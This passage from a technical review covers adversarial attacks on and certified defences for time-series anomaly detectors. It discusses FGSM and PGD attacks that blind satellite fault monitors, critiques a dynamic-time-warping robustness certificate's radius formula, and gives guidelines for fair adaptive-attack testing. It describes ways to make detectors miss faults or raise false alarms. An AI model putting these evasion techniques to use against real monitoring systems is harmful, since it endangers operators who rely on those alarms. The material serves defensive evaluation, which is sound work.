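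The proof also depends on the triangle inequality, which says that the distance between two points is never greater than the total distance through a third. The maximum norm satisfies this rule, so the result covers the usual attacks on the UCR archive. Dynamic time warping can violate it. For the series a = (0, 1, 1, 2), b = (0, 1, 2, 2) and c = (0, 2, 2, 2), the warping distance is 0 from a to b and 1 from b to c, but 1.41 from a to c. With this distance, the search could end at a series more than ε from the clean one, where the system's robustness no longer guarantees the label.

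### Attacks on anomaly detectors

When an anomaly detector is the only model, the attacker has to fool only that detector. *Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability* (Tariq, Le and Woo, 2022) attacked detectors that monitor machines for faults. A tampered reading could hide a fault or raise a false alarm.

Their targets included MSCRED, which compresses and rebuilds readings from many sensors; MTAD-GAT, which uses a graph neural network; and CLMPPCA, which forecasts readings and treats large errors as anomalies. The Korea Aerospace Research Institute uses CLMPPCA to monitor the satellite KOMPSAT-5. The team used data from that satellite, two NASA missions and a set of computer servers, as well as synthetic data. They scaled the readings to a standard deviation of 1 and applied FGSM and PGD with a budget of 0.1.

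Performance fell as low as 0% in some cases. In one example from KOMPSAT-5, CLMPPCA found the anomaly in the original readings, but after either attack it marked the entire input as anomalous. About 1% of the satellite data are real anomalies, so a detector that marked everything would have an F1 score of about 0.02. Operators would probably stop trusting its alarms, which would help an attacker hide a fault later.

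In these experiments, FGSM and PGD use the gradient of the anomaly detector itself, so even a one-step attack directly targets the detector. The results undermine the assumption that a model built to detect unusual signals will also detect unusual changes made to evade it, though they don't directly measure the weakness of a one-class SVM that uses entropy.

### A guarantee under dynamic time warping

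A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within some distance can change its decision. *Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) offers the first such guarantee for anomaly detectors when distance is measured by dynamic time warping. The method works with any existing detector and needs no retraining.

1. Make 1,000 copies of a window of 50 time steps, adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each.
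2. Remove some of the noise, compute the anomaly score of every copy, and use the median as the new score.
3. Find the largest Euclidean distance r that an attacker could move the window without pushing the median across the threshold.
4. Convert r into a warping distance e.

The third step works because moving the window by r shifts the noisy copies by only a limited amount relative to their spread. For σ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, the median score after an attack must lie between the 31st and 69th percentiles of the scores before the attack. If the 31st percentile is above the threshold, no change of that size can hide the anomaly. The method estimates these percentiles from a sample, so the guarantee holds with a probability of at least 99.9%.

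In the fourth step, the method draws an envelope around the series from the highest and lowest values within four time steps of each point. A second series inside the envelope may have a small warping distance from the first even if its values differ a lot, so a wider envelope weakens the guarantee. If r is no larger than R, the largest Euclidean change that fits inside the envelope, the certified radius is zero.

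Steep signals have wide envelopes. If a series rises by 0.1 per step, its values can move by 0.4 and stay inside the envelope, which makes R about 2.8 over 50 steps. With a slope of 0.01, R is about 0.28. With 1,000 copies and σ = 0.5, r can't exceed about 1.23, so the steeper series can't be certified.

### Errors in the certified radius

When r is larger than R, the paper gives the certified radius as √(M² + r² − R²) − M, where M is the widest gap between the series and its envelope. This is larger than the proof supports, because the derivation assumes that the attacker leaves the envelope at only one time step, and leaving it at several can work better. Suppose there are two steps, each with a gap of 1, and r = 2. The formula gives a radius of 0.73. But an attacker who goes 0.41 beyond the envelope at both steps reaches a Euclidean distance of 2 from the series while being only 0.59 from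 the envelope. The triangle inequality gives a valid radius of r − R, which is 0.59 here.

The correction does not change the share of certified windows, because both formulas are positive whenever r is larger than R. But the published radii are generally too large, and the error can be substantial. For 50 steps with gaps of 0.05 and r − R = 0.1, the printed formula gives 0.24.

Under the default settings, the warping radius can't exceed the Euclidean limit of about 1.23, yet one model's published results include maximum radii of 2.24 to 2.35 on three datasets. Radii that large would require far more than 1,000 noisy copies.

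### Radius and accuracy

Liu and colleagues tested three anomaly detectors on eight datasets. The share of windows with a certificate ranged from 11% to 99.9%, and the average reported radius from 0.011 to 0.351. More noise gives larger radii but eventually harms detection. The table shows this for one detector, COUTA, on server data and on a series from the UCR Anomaly Archive. Without smoothing, its F1 score was 0.675 on the server data and 0.672 on the UCR series.

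| σ | Servers: F1 | Average radius | Certified | UCR-1: F1 | Average radius | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.504 | 0.025 | 52% | 0.871 | 0.023 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.624 | 0.083 | 78% | 0.949 | 0.177 | 69% |
| 1.0 | 0.673 | 0.121 | 83% | 0.919 | 0.309 | 75% |
| 2.0 | 0.315 | 0.456 | 95% | 0.821 | 0.541 | 83% |

These radii are small compared with ordinary attacks. Changing each of 50 steps by the usual limit of 0.1 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean size of 0.71. The average radius of 0.177, spread evenly over the same steps, allows about 0.025 per step, a quarter of that limit, even before correcting the formula.

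The certified share doesn't measure whether the decisions are right. On a set of credit-card transactions, smoothing lowered COUTA's F1 score from 0.192 to 0.003 while certifying 99.86% of windows. A detector that flagged everything would be perfectly stable but useless, and it would also score 0.003, because only 0.17% of the test data are anomalies.

Liu and colleagues also ran a warping-based attack with a budget of 1.0 on four datasets. On UCR-1, it cut the unprotected detector's F1 score to 0.084. Under the same attack, the detector scored 0.948 with the new defence and 0.761 with an earlier defence certified for Euclidean distance. The budget was well above the average certified radius, so these scores are not guaranteed against other attacks. On data from a Mars rover, the new defence scored higher under attack (0.784) than in a separate run without one (0.706), which suggests that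 the attack was poorly suited to the smoothed detector.

The median and the noise removal are more likely reasons for the better scores than dynamic time warping, which affects the calculation of the radius but not the detector's decision. The warping certificate also covers no series beyond those the ordinary guarantee already covers, because its proof shows that every series within the warping radius is also within the Euclidean distance r.

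This kind of certificate also suits fault detection better than tampering detection. A fault is present before the attacker changes the readings, and the defender wants the alarm to stay on. An adversarial series starts out clean, so if a detector accepts the clean series and is certified not to change its decision within some radius, it is guaranteed to accept every adversarial version within that radius. A tampering detector needs the guarantee in Tramèr's definition, that the system either gives the correct label or raises a flag.

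### What a fair test needs

In a fair test, the designers fix the detector first. They choose the measures, the normality model and the threshold using only clean data, then state what the attacker knows and how large a change they claim the detector can withstand. The threshold should give a low false-alarm rate, such as the 1% that Carlini and Wagner suggest for comparisons, and stay the same for every attack.

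The first attacks can ignore the detector, but they should be strong. The tester increases the number of steps until the success rate stops rising, and repeats attacks that start from random points. At least one attack should work differently from BIM, and at least one should produce a smooth change or alter only a short interval, because entropy and fluctuation measures are known to be weak against such changes. If the threat includes timing shifts, the test must include an attack that can produce them, and someone has to check that the altered series still belong to their original class.

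The main test is an attack on the whole system, including any filtering, normalisation or random selection that comes before the measures. For measures that count matches, the tester should try both smooth approximations of the counts and a gradient-free search. For a detector that makes random choices, the attack should average over many of those choices at every step. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* recommends keeping the attack as simple as possible, because it is easier to see why a simple attack failed.

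Several checks can reveal a broken attack. Success should rise with the perturbation budget and reach 100% when there is no limit, because the attacker could then replace the series with a clean one from another class. The adaptive attack should succeed at least as often as one designed without knowledge of the detector. The tester can also calculate the robust accuracy that the results imply at half the budget and compare it with that of a classifier trained on the same data to resist attacks.

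*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends scoring each input by the attack that works best against it. Suppose one attack fools both the classifier and the detector on 40 of 100 series, and another fools both on a different 40. The average success rate is 40%, but an attacker who can try both attacks succeeds on 80% of the series.

The designers should also publish their code, so that people with more reason to break the detector can try. Seven of the ten detectors from 2017 had no public code, so Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild them. If the designers later change the detector to stop a successful attack, they need to test it with a new adaptive attack, because the old one was designed for the previous version.
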